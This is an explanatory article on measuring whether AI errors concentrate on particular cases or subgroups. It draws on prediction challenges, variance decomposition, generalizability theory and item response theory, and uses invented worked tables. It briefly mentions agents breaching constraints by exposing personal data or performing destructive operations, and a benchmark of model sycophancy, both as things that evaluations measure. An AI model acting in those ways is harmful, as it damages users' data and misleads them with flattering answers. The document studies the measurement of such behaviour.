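# Whether AI errors concentrate on particular cases and subgroups

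## What it means for errors to concentrate

Error concentration is the degree to which AI systems' mistakes fall on particular cases or groups of cases rather than spreading evenly across all cases. An average score doesn't measure this. Two programs that read X-rays can both be right nine times in ten, even if one misses the same unusual fracture whenever it appears and the other makes mistakes at random. Errors can also concentrate in ordinary statistical prediction. In the Fragile Families Challenge, many teams tried to predict how the lives of the same families would turn out. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

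### The table behind an average score

The analysis starts from a table with one row for each system and one column for each case, where each cell holds that system's error on that case. A system is whatever produces the answers, whether a statistical method, a trained model, or a model together with the software around it. A case, also called an item, example or instance, is one thing the systems are tested on, such as a patient, a family, an exam question or an office task.

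Most AI testing produces such a table. A benchmark is a standard set of cases that many systems attempt under the same rules. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the system gets a score on every case, often 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the evaluator then reduces the scores to a few summary numbers. *What are the best systems?* (2022) presents the same procedure in mathematical notation, where each system has one score per case and the scores are then aggregated, usually by taking the mean. Researchers rarely publish the individual scores, but *ClinEdge* (2026), a medical benchmark, prints its whole grid of passes and fails for 7 systems on 32 cases.

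The aggregate score is the average of a row, or the total error divided by the number of cases. It doesn't show which cases had the errors or how many cases there were, so 80% looks the same for ten cases as for a thousand. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding the cells after averaging them, since nobody can recover the cells from the average.

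An average also depends on which cases the evaluator chose. Burnell and colleagues describe a program that classifies faces and does worse on darker skin. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would sharply raise its measured accuracy. For this reason, NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same percentage can estimate either, but with different uncertainty.

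### What counts as an error

The error recorded in each cell depends on the task. When a system predicts a quantity, the error is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. If the system predicts a school grade of 3, the error is 1 when the actual grade is 2 and 4 when it is 1. Squaring tends to concentrate the total error on fewer cases, because one pupil missed by two grade points adds as much to it as four pupils missed by one. Evaluators compute these errors on held-out data, cases they kept back from the modellers, so that a model cannot score well by memorising the answers.

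A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. On a question with a known answer, its error is 1 if it answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. If the model also states how confident it is, its error can be measured with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Stating 90% confidence in a wrong answer therefore gives a score of 0.81.

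An agent is a system, now usually built on a language model, that acts in steps, such as searching the web, editing files or sending a booking request. The software that gives the model these tools and turns its output into actions is called the scaffold, and an agent's row in the table describes the model and scaffold together. An agent can err by failing its task or by taking an unwanted action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists constraints, such as exposing no personal data and performing no destructive operations, and uses a language model to check each task for breaches. It measures how often breaches occur separately from how severe they are. Because an agent can finish its task and still break a constraint, the same systems and cases give two tables, one of failed tasks and one of breaches, and errors may well concentrate in one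 but not the other.

### Four sources of variation

Pharmacists reading handwritten prescriptions illustrate four reasons the cells of a table differ. A prescription so smudged that nearly every pharmacist misreads it shows a case effect. A careless pharmacist who misreads more of everything shows a system effect. A pharmacist who is as good as her colleagues except with one doctor's handwriting, which only she finds illegible, shows an interaction. An interaction depends on the pairing of pharmacist and prescription, so it can't be identified from the general record of either one. The same pharmacist may also misread a prescription on Friday evening that she read correctly on Monday. This is run-to-run variation, where a run is one attempt by one system at one case.

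Invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of three systems failed each of four cases.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| System B | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| System C | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Average | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

The overall failure rate is 30%. Case 4 has a failure rate of 60%, so its case effect is +30 points. System A has a failure rate of 20%, so its system effect is −10 points. Case 2 is fairly easy, with a case effect of −10 points. If only the system and case effects mattered, A would fail Case 2 in 30 − 10 − 10 = 10% of runs. It actually fails in none, and the 10-point difference is the interaction. Run-to-run variation occurs within cells. For example, A fails Case 4 in half its runs, and nothing about A or Case 4 determines which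 runs fail.

A case effect depends on which systems are in the table, so a case that looks very hard among three weak systems may look ordinary once a stronger one is added. Also, an evaluator who runs each system only once on each case cannot separate the interaction from run-to-run variation, because a single failure could come from either. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how far rewording a question changes a language model's answer, has a similar limit. With one run per question and wording, any leftover run-to-run variation is mixed with the effect of the wording.

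The layout comes from educational testing, with people in place of systems and test items in place of cases. NCME's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of teaching slides, shows such a table, with an average for each person and each item. It calls the design crossed because every person answers every item. Crossing matters because if System A had been tested only on Cases 1 and 2, and System C only on Cases 3 and 4, nobody could tell whether C was the weaker system or had the harder cases.

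Older test theory put everything that separates an observed score from a "true" one into a single error term. Generalizability theory splits that term by source, as Brennan (1992) explains in *Generalizability Theory*. Each source then has a variance share, the fraction of the total variation that comes from it. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) describes the method as classical and its application to language models as recent. Language model research has also adopted the vocabulary. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) works with model effects, item effects and interactions between models and items.

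### Ten cases and two systems

Suppose that Systems A and B each score 80% on the same ten cases. Very different tables fit that description:

- Shared failures: both systems always fail Cases 1 and 2 and always solve the rest.
- Independent failures: each system fails every case with probability 0.2, with no link between the two systems or between one run and the next.
- Separate failures: A always fails Cases 1 and 2, which B always solves, and B always fails Cases 3 and 4, which A always solves.

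Suppose two systems each fail 20% of cases. The chance that both fail a randomly chosen case is 20% if they fail the same cases, 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if their failures are independent, and 0% if their failures never overlap.

| | Score of each system | Both fail | Same result from both | One system solves the case in all of five runs | One system solves it in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
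| Shared failures | 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Independent failures | 80% | 4% | 68% | 33% | 99.97% |
| Separate failures | 80% | 0% | 60% | 80% | 80% |

(With independent failures the 80% is a long-run average. A single pass over the ten cases gives exactly eight successes only about 30% of the time.)

Someone who asks B for a second opinion on A's answer gains nothing if both fail on the same cases. If they never fail on the same case, at least one of them is always right, though the user still has to find out which.

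The measures in the last two columns come from agent testing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses both: pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves every time. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats success on every run as the direct measure of reliability, and the average success rate as a measure of capability. Here the two measures make the independent pattern easy to identify, since 0.8 multiplied by itself five times is only 0.33. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about accuracy in general, and add that a fixed set of failures is easier to manage, because developers can find the bad cases and put guardrails around them. Repeated runs of A cannot distinguish shared failures from separate ones, because A's row is identical in the two patterns. The difference shows only when A's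 row is compared with B's.

The 4% figure is the baseline, the rate of joint failure expected from the two systems' accuracies alone, and it comes from multiplying their error rates. Error overlap is how often the systems actually fail on the same cases compared with that baseline. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure it by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the expected one. In the example, the result is 5 if the systems fail on the same cases, 1 if their failures are independent and 0 if they never fail on the same case.

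The rate at which two systems agree is a poor guide to whether they fail on the same cases. If two systems are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right on about 64% of cases and both be wrong on about 4%, so they will agree on 68% by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with human viewers, notes that any two decision makers agree to some degree by chance, and that when both are usually right, their few errors provide most of the evidence about how alike they are.

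Overlap above the baseline does not by itself show a fault in either system, since some cases may be hard for everyone. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) uses independence as its baseline to stay neutral on whether a joint failure was reasonable. Ten cases are also very few. If two unrelated systems each fail exactly two of them, there is a 62% chance that the failures do not overlap at all, so one pass with no overlap is weak evidence of separate failures. The chance that they fail the same two cases is about 2%.

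### Three claims in one phrase

"The errors concentrate" can mean that a few cases account for most of one system's errors, that different systems fail on the same cases, or that errors are more common in an identifiable subgroup, a set of cases that share a stated feature such as a language or a skin tone. Each can be true without the other two, but writers easily switch between them, perhaps because a single table of poor results can show all three.

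Suppose two AI systems repeatedly answer the same hundred exam questions, fifty in English and fifty in Spanish. System A always fails the same ten questions, and System B always fails its own ten. Each set has five questions in each language, and the two sets share one question. All of each system's errors therefore fall on a tenth of the questions, but both systems have the same error rate in English as in Spanish, and one shared failure in a hundred is the overlap expected by chance (0.1 × 0.1).

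An example from Bommasani and colleagues shows that errors can overlap across models without concentrating on one group or on a few cases. Alice and Angelique belong to one group, and Bob and Bernardo belong to another. Two models both misclassify Alice and Bob and classify Angelique and Bernardo correctly. The models fail together twice as often as chance predicts, but each group has an error rate of one half, and the errors affect half the population. In a companion example, one model misclassifies Alice and Bob, while the other misclassifies Angelique and Bernardo. Both models still make errors on both groups, but no person is misclassified by both. Group averages are the same in the two examples, so they cannot be used to tell them apart.

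The subgroup claim can also be true on its own. In another version of the hundred-question example, System A fails each Spanish question with probability 0.3 and each English one with probability 0.1, independently on every run, while System B fails every question with probability 0.2. A fails three times as often on Spanish questions, but no question stands out from the others in its language, and any ten Spanish questions account for only 15% of A's errors over many runs. Both systems fail together on 6% of Spanish questions and 2% of English ones, which averages to 4%, the chance level. Detecting the gap between languages requires a record of each question's language, which the cells alone do not contain.

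The claims are separable, but a weakness in one subgroup can look like errors concentrating on particular questions. If B has the same weakness in Spanish as A, both fail on 9% of Spanish questions and 1% of English ones, or 5% overall. That is above the 4% baseline, and an analyst without the language labels might attribute the excess to a handful of unusually hard questions. Within each language, however, the overlap is what chance would produce.

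## What prediction challenges found about cases and methods

The Fragile Families Challenge suits the study of shared errors because so many teams made predictions for the same cases. Salganik and colleagues used the common task method, a research design from machine learning. The organiser gives every participant the same data, asks them all to predict the same outcomes, and scores the predictions with one measure on held-out cases. Participants can use any technique they like. If everyone predicts badly, the failure is hard to attribute to one researcher or technique.

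### 160 teams and six outcomes

The data came from the Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which was designed to understand families formed by unmarried parents and has followed thousands of children born in large US cities around 2000. Interviewers questioned mothers, fathers, caregivers, teachers and eventually the children. They also visited homes to test vocabulary, measure height and weight, and observe the neighbourhood. For the Challenge, the organisers compiled the data collected up to age nine into a file of 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, leaving out genetic and geographic information to protect privacy.

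The study had also collected data at age 15, but researchers outside the project did not have it yet. The organisers picked six outcomes from it: the child's grade point average (GPA), the child's grit (self-rated perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, whether the main caregiver had been laid off, and whether that caregiver had taken part in job training. Teams received these outcomes for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The organisers used some of the remaining families for a public leaderboard during the contest and kept the outcomes of the others, the holdout set, hidden until the end. This task was easier than real forecasting because teams could learn from some families' outcomes at age 15 before predicting the others'.

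The Challenge ran from March to August 2017. It drew 457 applications, and 160 teams made valid submissions. Salganik and colleagues report the scores as R², which compares a submission's squared errors with those of someone who predicts the training average for every family:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome among the training families. Both sums run over the holdout families. A perfect submission scores 1, one that is as accurate as predicting ȳ for every family scores 0, and a less accurate one scores below 0.

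The best submissions had an R² of about 0.2 for material hardship and GPA and about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes. Their typical error, measured as the square root of the mean squared error, was about 11% smaller than from guessing the average every time for the first two outcomes, and 2.5% smaller for the other four. These figures are slightly too high because the organisers used the same holdout data to choose the best of 160 submissions and to report its score, though they thought the effect was probably small.

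The organisers also built a benchmark, a simple regression on four variables chosen by a subject expert. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The benchmark beat many submissions and did only slightly worse than the best. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, expressed the gap for the yes-or-no outcomes as a bet. Someone who uses the best submission's probabilities to bet at odds set from the benchmark can expect to win about one cent per dollar on layoffs, half a cent on evictions, and practically nothing on job training.

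### Squared error by team and family

For each outcome, Salganik and colleagues drew a heatmap with a row for each team and a column for each family, where a darker cell means a larger squared error. They sorted the rows by accuracy and the columns by difficulty. The shade changes mainly from column to column, which suggests that error depended more on the family than on the technique. All the teams predicted many of the families accurately and did badly on the same few. Sorting alone would not produce this pattern, because if each team's misses had fallen at random, averaging a column over so many teams would have left the columns nearly the same shade.

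The article itself gives no variance share for either the family or the technique.

Two other results seem to support the same reading. For every outcome, the two submissions that differed most were closer to each other than the best submission was to what actually happened to the families. The organisers also tried ensembles, which combine several models' predictions and tend to help when the models make different mistakes, but these brought no substantial improvement.

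The teams tried many techniques, and all of them missed the same families, which could suggest that the obstacle lies in the families or in the data about them. In *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, a commentary published alongside the article, Garip called the pattern curious and thought it needed more scrutiny. She wrote that the predictions were accurate for most people whatever the method, and consistently off for a subset of families. She asked whether the surveys had missed something essential to those families, and whether the data were at fault as much as the methods.

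### How different the methods were

The teams worked in different ways. Princeton University's *Projecting the Outcomes of People’s Lives with AI Isn’t So Simple* (2020) describes how Claudia Roberts, a computer science student, trained 200 models to predict GPA. After the organisers challenged her to look at the data as a social scientist would, she went through the survey questions by hand and cut about 13,000 variables to 1,000. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* describes an entry that used three kinds of model: random forests, which average many decision trees; gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct the errors so far; and the elastic net, a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables.

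The leading entries also had a good deal in common. LASSO, a form of regression that drops many variables by setting their weights to exactly zero, had a part in the best entries for four of the six outcomes. It helped choose the variables in the winning entry for GPA, grit and layoff. The team with the best result on material hardship used it twice, first to prepare the data before filling in missing answers and then to make the predictions (Stanescu, Wang and Yamauchi, *Using LASSO to Assist Imputation and Predict Child Well-being*).

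The scoring rule is a more fundamental reason the predictions were similar. To minimise squared error, a team should predict for each family the average outcome among all families with the same recorded data. Every sensible technique tries to estimate that average, so two techniques that do it well will give similar predictions, however different their code. The teams used diverse algorithms, but they all had the same file, the same training families and the same target. The Challenge is therefore good evidence that switching between the standard algorithms of 2017 would not have produced accurate predictions for the families that every team predicted badly. It is much weaker evidence about what someone could do with other information.

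### The arithmetic of rare events

The claim that every team missed the same families has a more serious problem, at least for the yes-or-no outcomes. If 60 of 1,000 families are evicted and every team predicts a probability of 0.06 for every family, each evicted family adds (1 − 0.06)² = 0.88 to the total squared error, and each of the others adds 0.06² = 0.0036. The 60 evicted families add 53.0 and the other 940 add 3.4, so 6% of the families account for 94% of the error.

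If the event happens to a fraction p of families and every team predicts p for every family, the families with the event contribute p(1 − p)² to the mean squared error, and the rest contribute (1 − p)p². The total is p(1 − p), so the families with the event account for a share of 1 − p, which grows as the event becomes rarer.

Domingue and colleagues give the event rates in the training data, along with R² for the benchmark and for the best submission:

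| Outcome | Families with the event | Their share of squared error if every team predicts the event rate | Benchmark R² | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | 6% | 94% | 0.014 | 0.044 |
| Layoff | 21% | 79% | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Job training | 23% | 77% | 0.049 | 0.050 |

The third column doesn't depend on any technique. A team could produce the dark columns without opening the data file, by submitting the same number for every family. If all the teams did that, every row of the heatmap would be identical, and all the variation in error would be between families. The columns would look the same even if eviction were a lottery in which every family had a 6% risk, so that no family was harder to predict than any other before the draw.

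Real submissions did not give every family the same probability, but an R² this low means they came close. If the best eviction submission was calibrated, about 10% of the families it gave a 10% chance were evicted, and likewise at every other level. For calibrated probabilities, the average prediction for families with the event exceeds the average for the others by exactly R². With an R² of 0.044, the averages would be about 10% for the evicted families and 6% for the rest. Any team with predictions like these will have a large error on nearly every evicted family and a small error on nearly everyone else.

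Salganik and colleagues write that the hardest cases to predict tend to be those far from the training average. This is clearest for the three yes-or-no outcomes, where errors are large for families who experienced the event and small for the others. This changes the answer to Garip's question, because the families that every method missed for eviction are roughly the families who were evicted. Their columns in the heatmap are dark because of what happened to them by age 15, and the heatmap doesn't show that anything set them apart at age nine. It also can't be used to identify unpredictable families in advance, since a family's prediction error can be calculated only once the outcome is known.

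### What survives in grades and hardship

GPA, grit and material hardship are measured on scales, so the rare-event formula does not apply to them directly. For GPA and hardship, the best submissions scored about 0.2, so their predictions did move away from the average. If the concentration of errors reflects anything beyond arithmetic, it should appear in these two outcomes.

A milder form of the objection still holds, because if an outcome follows a bell curve and every team predicts its average, the most extreme tenth of cases accounts for 44% of the squared error. The GPA predictions also stayed closer to the middle than the grades did. *The unpredictability of life outcomes*, a set of slides by Salganik and Edin (2024), compares predicted and actual GPA for three young people from the study. The predictions were 3.06, 3.04 and 2.71, and the actual grades were 1.50, 3.75 and 1.25. Salganik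 and Edin chose these three to illustrate how predictions fail, so they are not typical, but they show how different teams can make large errors on the same cases. The predictions span 0.35 points and the grades span 2.5, so any team that predicted something near 3 for each person would have made a large error on two of the three.

The table shows how much agreement between teams to expect from low accuracy alone, using two calibrated submissions that each score 0.2. In the first case, the submissions use unrelated information, as if one team had only school records, the other had only health records, and neither kind of record could be used to predict the other. In the second, they use the same information and make the same predictions. Distances are average squared differences, in units of the outcome's variance.

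| | Unrelated information | Same information |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the two submissions | 0.4 | 0 |
| Distance from each submission to the truth | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation between their errors | 0.75 | 1 |
| R² of their average | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The middle column describes two calibrated submissions with unrelated predictions, each with an R² of 0.2. Each set of predictions therefore has 0.2 of the outcome's variance. Because the predictions are unrelated, their variances add up, and the distance between them is 0.4. Each submission leaves 0.8 of the outcome's variance unexplained. Of that, 0.6 is variation that neither submission explains, which appears in both sets of errors, so the correlation between the errors is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. Averaging the submissions halves each signal but keeps both, and R² rises to 0.3.

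Even two teams using unrelated information would make predictions closer to each other than to the truth, and would make their large errors on mostly the same children. If their submissions are calibrated and have equal scores, the predictions are closer to each other whenever R² is below one third, and every submission to the Challenge scored well below that. The finding that the teams predicted one another better than the truth is therefore less surprising than it sounds. It is still somewhat informative, because the organisers compared the most divergent pair, and an extreme enough submission could have been further from another submission than from the truth. But it doesn't show whether the teams had found the same signal or different ones.

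The ensembles are better evidence. If the teams had picked up different parts of what the data could reveal, even a simple average of two teams' predictions should have been noticeably more accurate, and an average of many should have improved further. Salganik and colleagues found no substantial gain. This suggests the right-hand column, where the submissions all capture the same signal and there is little more to find. The benchmark also fits this reading, because it predicted almost as well as the best submissions with only four variables.

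What survives, I think the evidence allows us to say, is narrower than the heatmaps suggest at first sight.

The teams extracted much the same information from the file, and that information left most of the differences between children unexplained. The children with the largest prediction errors may have nothing else in common, and a technique that no team submitted might have extracted more.

### Whether more data would help

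Garip distinguishes two explanations for why the obstacle might lie "in the cases or in the data". The surveys may fail to capture relevant parts of people's lives, or lives may be too idiosyncratic to predict beyond a certain ceiling. Sara McLanahan, who led the Fragile Families study, described a similar choice in Princeton University's account. Either luck plays a major role, or social scientists' theories leave out important variables, and she thought it too early to know which. To look for the origins of the errors, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*.

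Garip also raises the possibility that the data set was too small for machine learning to predict as well as it can. The teams had outcomes for at most about 2,100 training families and nearly 13,000 variables, or roughly six variables per family. With so few families, a real pattern in the data can be impossible to distinguish from a coincidence. All the teams would then miss the families to which the pattern applied, which would produce the same heatmap.

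In a later contest, PreFer (Predicting Fertility), participants predicted whether people aged 18 to 45 in the Netherlands would have a child within the next three years. They used official registers, which cover the full Dutch population and record life courses in detail but not what people want, and the LISS panel, a much smaller survey that covers attitudes and intentions, including whether people mean to have children. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, report that over 150 people took part between April and October 2024 and submitted more than 70 models, ranging from logistic regression to a large language model that one team had trained further on the register data. PreFer therefore had more data and newer methods than the earlier Challenge, which was limited to a small sample and the techniques of 2017.

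Predictions of births from both survey and register data were only modestly accurate. Chance in conception and in the survival of a pregnancy limits how accurate such predictions can be, but even the best models fell short of that limit. The survey-based predictions were slightly better than the register-based ones, even though the registers were far larger. Sivak and Stulp conclude that a small sample is unlikely to be the main reason for the modest accuracy, and suggest that life outcomes may be inherently unpredictable. Because the models fell short of the limit, some of the remaining error could instead come from missing information that neither source records.

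Feeding the best register-based model's probabilities into the best survey-based model raised accuracy only slightly. Ensembles had similarly failed in the Fragile Families Challenge, but this was a more demanding test because the two models drew on different kinds of data. If intentions and life histories had provided largely separate information about who would have a child, combining them should have helped more.

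The PreFer results support the finding of low predictability, but they don't show whether the models misjudged the same people, because the published results compare the accuracy of whole models and include no table of errors by person. A heatmap of those errors would also need careful reading. Having a child within three years is a yes-or-no outcome, and if only a minority of participants did so, the heatmap would show high errors for them across models simply because the outcome was uncommon, whatever the models had learned. A more informative comparison would test whether different models gave low probabilities to the same people among those who had a child. Some of the material for this exists. Entrants in the survey half of PreFer had to submit working code and models as well as predictions, and the Fragile Families organisers have published the predictions and code from their own contest.

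## How to measure the share of error that belongs to the case

The Fragile Families heatmaps suggest that error depended mostly on the family, but a shaded picture doesn't show whether "mostly" means 60% or 99%. Variance decomposition puts a number on it. The method treats every error in the table as a sum of five parts:

error = overall mean + system effect + case effect + interaction + run-to-run noise

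In symbols, the error of system s on case c in run r is

X = μ + α(s) + β(c) + γ(s,c) + ε(s,c,r)

Here μ is the average of all the errors, α(s) is the system effect, β(c) is the case effect, γ(s,c) is the interaction, and ε is the distance between one run and the cell's long-run average. If the effects are independent of each other, their variances add up to the total variance:

σ²(total) = σ²(system) + σ²(case) + σ²(interaction) + σ²(noise)

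The share of variance due to cases is σ²(case) divided by σ²(total), and the other shares are calculated the same way. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out what the method assumes when applied to language models: effects are additive and independent, repeated runs are interchangeable, and any rewordings of a prompt test the same thing. A rewording that also changes the answer format would violate the last assumption.

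### Three systems and four cases

Each number in this invented table is one system's error on one case.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Average | System effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| System B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0 |
| System C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Average | 0.133 | 0.167 | 0.233 | 0.867 | 0.35 | |
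| Case effect | −0.217 | −0.183 | −0.117 | +0.517 | | |

The total sum of squares is 1.110, found by subtracting the mean, 0.35, from each of the twelve errors, squaring the results and adding them up. The part that lies with cases is 1.083, which is the sum of the four squared case effects multiplied by three, because each effect applies to three cells. The same calculation for systems gives 4 × (0.05² + 0² + 0.05²) = 0.020, which leaves 0.007.

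| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Estimated variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1.083 | 97.6% | 0.1200 | 97.3% |
| Systems | 0.020 | 1.8% | 0.0022 | 1.8% |
| Interaction and noise together | 0.007 | 0.6% | 0.0011 | 0.9% |

Cases account for about 98% of the sum of squares and systems for 2%. The last two columns correct for chance, since averages of noisy numbers differ a little even when there is no real difference between them. The correction divides each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom (3 for cases, 2 for systems, 6 for the remainder), subtracts the remainder's result from the other two, and divides each difference by the number of cells in each average. For cases, this is (0.3611 − 0.0011) / 3 = 0.12. The subtraction can produce a negative variance when the real effect is close to zero. When it does, *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more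 than the patient* (2026) keeps the negative value while solving for the other components and then reports it as zero.

C's average error is a third higher than A's, yet the share for systems is only 2% because the cases differ much more than the systems do. The share therefore doesn't indicate whether choosing A over C is worthwhile.

### How the sample changes the shares

Without Case 4, the same arithmetic gives 44% to cases, 44% to systems and 12% to the remainder. With Case 4 included and a System D added that has an error of 0.9 on every case, it gives 40% to cases, 46% to systems and 14% to the remainder. Neither change alters the results for Systems A, B and C.

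A variance share therefore depends on which systems and cases are evaluated. If an evaluator compares five near-identical models, almost all the variation will come from differences between cases. If they add a much weaker model, a large share will come from differences between systems.

The number of systems also limits how precisely anyone can estimate their variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers benchmarks graded by a language model, notes that the interaction and noise components may have tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, while the system variance has only the number of systems minus one. In the example, three systems give two degrees of freedom, and adding cases does not change that.

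### One run per cell

The remainder in the worked table mixes interaction with noise because each cell holds a single run. A second run of every cell would separate them. Half the average squared difference between the two runs estimates the noise variance, and any of the remainder above that is interaction. In the example, noise could account for the whole remainder if two runs of the same cell typically differed by about 0.05. *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs for this reason, and warns that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". Adding more factors to the design doesn't solve the problem. The depression study varied the patient, model, prompt template, answer format and view of the data, which gives 31 effects, but it had only one observation per combination, so its highest-order interaction is mixed with error.

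Noise matters far more when the outcome is pass or fail. Suppose the twelve numbers are failure probabilities, and the evaluator records single runs as 0 or 1. The overall failure rate is 0.35, so the variance of a single result is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. A cell with failure probability p has a noise variance of p(1 − p), which averages 0.135 across the table. Noise now accounts for 59% of the variance, cases for 40%, and systems and interaction together for the remaining 1%. The case share has fallen from 98% to 40%, with the same systems and cases, because it now describes single attempts instead of long-run averages.

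*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the law of total variance to split the uncertainty of a benchmark score into prediction noise, which comes from the randomness of each answer, and data noise, which comes from the limited sample of questions. A published figure for the case's share of error is hard to interpret unless readers know whether it refers to single runs or to averages over several runs.

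### From variance to reliability

Generalizability theory uses the variance components to estimate how consistent a score would be under new conditions. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, count it among the three main theories of measurement error, along with classical test theory and item response theory. The analyst first chooses an object of measurement, which is whatever is being compared or scored. Variance that belongs to the object is signal, and whether the rest counts as error depends on the purpose of the measurement.

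If the purpose is to rank systems on a shared set of n cases, only interaction and noise count as error:

Eρ² = σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(interaction and noise) / n]

This is the generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. If the purpose is to estimate a system's error rate on the wider population of cases, the luck of drawing easy or hard cases counts too:

Φ = σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + (σ²(case) + σ²(interaction and noise)) / n]

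Φ is the index of dependability. For the worked table, with n = 4, Eρ² is 0.89 and Φ is 0.07. Four cases are enough to rank A, B and C fairly reliably, but the average errors of A, B and C are almost useless as estimates of performance on other cases, since one more case like Case 4 would raise all three. If the variance components are right, a test with 100 cases would give a Φ of about 0.65. This kind of projection is called a decision study.

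The gap is wide because the cases differ greatly. In an example from NCME's slides, the test conditions differ little in difficulty, and the two coefficients are 0.74 and 0.68.

The table also shows why a case effect doesn't change the ranking of the systems. C's error is 0.1 higher than A's on every case, including Case 4, where both do badly. Subtracting A's row from C's removes the difficulty of each case. This only works in a crossed design, where both systems attempt every case.

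An interaction between system and case doesn't cancel when we compare two systems. If we replace Case 4 with a case on which A's error is 0.8 and C's is 0.2, C's average becomes 0.225 while A's stays at 0.30. Which system ranks higher then depends on whether the evaluator included that case.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply this reasoning to agent leaderboards, where each entry pairs a language model with a scaffold. A model that suits one scaffold unusually well gains an advantage that is signal to a customer buying the pair and error to a researcher comparing models. When the object is the model, their reliability formula for a single benchmark is

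Eρ² = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(M×task)/n(tasks) + σ²(M×scaffold)/n(scaffolds) + σ²(rest)/(n(tasks) × n(scaffolds))]

Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but not the third. With two scaffolds, half the model-by-scaffold variance would remain even with an infinite number of tasks. Hardy and colleagues find that leaderboards rank complete systems with a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, and the underlying models with a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84. Using a language model to grade answers creates a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that if the grading model favours some systems over others, only adding more judges will average that out.

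*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested the safety of five models under every combination of four scaffolds and four benchmarks. About 59% of the random variance was an interaction between model and benchmark, so a model's rank depended heavily on the benchmark used. The generalizability coefficient was 0.25, and it rose to 0.58 without the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But the 95% interval around the 0.25 runs from 0 to 0.88, so five models are too few to establish whether the rankings are worthless or quite good.

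### Item response theory

Percentages can distort these measurements because they stop at 0 and 100. A system that solves 98% of easy cases can gain at most two percentage points on them, while the same improvement in skill might add twenty points on harder cases. A decomposition of percentages counts this difference as an interaction between system and case, even if the system has no particular strength or weakness on any case. Item response theory avoids this problem by placing systems and cases on a common scale with no floor or ceiling.

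The one-parameter version, also called the Rasch model, gives the probability that system s solves case c as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(s) − b(c)))

where θ(s) is the system's ability and b(c) is the case's difficulty. If they are equal, the system solves the case half the time. A system one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and one two units above succeeds 88% of the time. One extra unit of ability raises success from 50% to 73% on a medium case but only from 98.2% to 99.3% on a very easy one. In both cases it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, about 2.7.

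On the log-odds scale, the Rasch model is the earlier decomposition without the interaction. It treats each result as random, with a probability set by the system's ability and the case's difficulty, so anything those two numbers don't explain counts as chance. If the model gives a system a 50% chance of solving a case that the system reliably solves, a single run can't show that the estimate is wrong. *Models*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, points out that AI evaluators can repeat the question and estimate the probability directly, which examiners of people generally can't do. They can then check the model's requirement that systems rank in the same order on every case. A system that beats its rival at mathematics but loses to it at coding violates that requirement.

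The Rasch model also implies that once we know how many cases a system solved, knowing which ones tells us nothing more about its ability. Stanford AIMS Lab explains that summarizing a system's results as an average relies on this assumption.

The two-parameter model relaxes this by giving each case a discrimination, a(c), that sets how sharply success rises with ability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−a(c)(θ(s) − b(c)))

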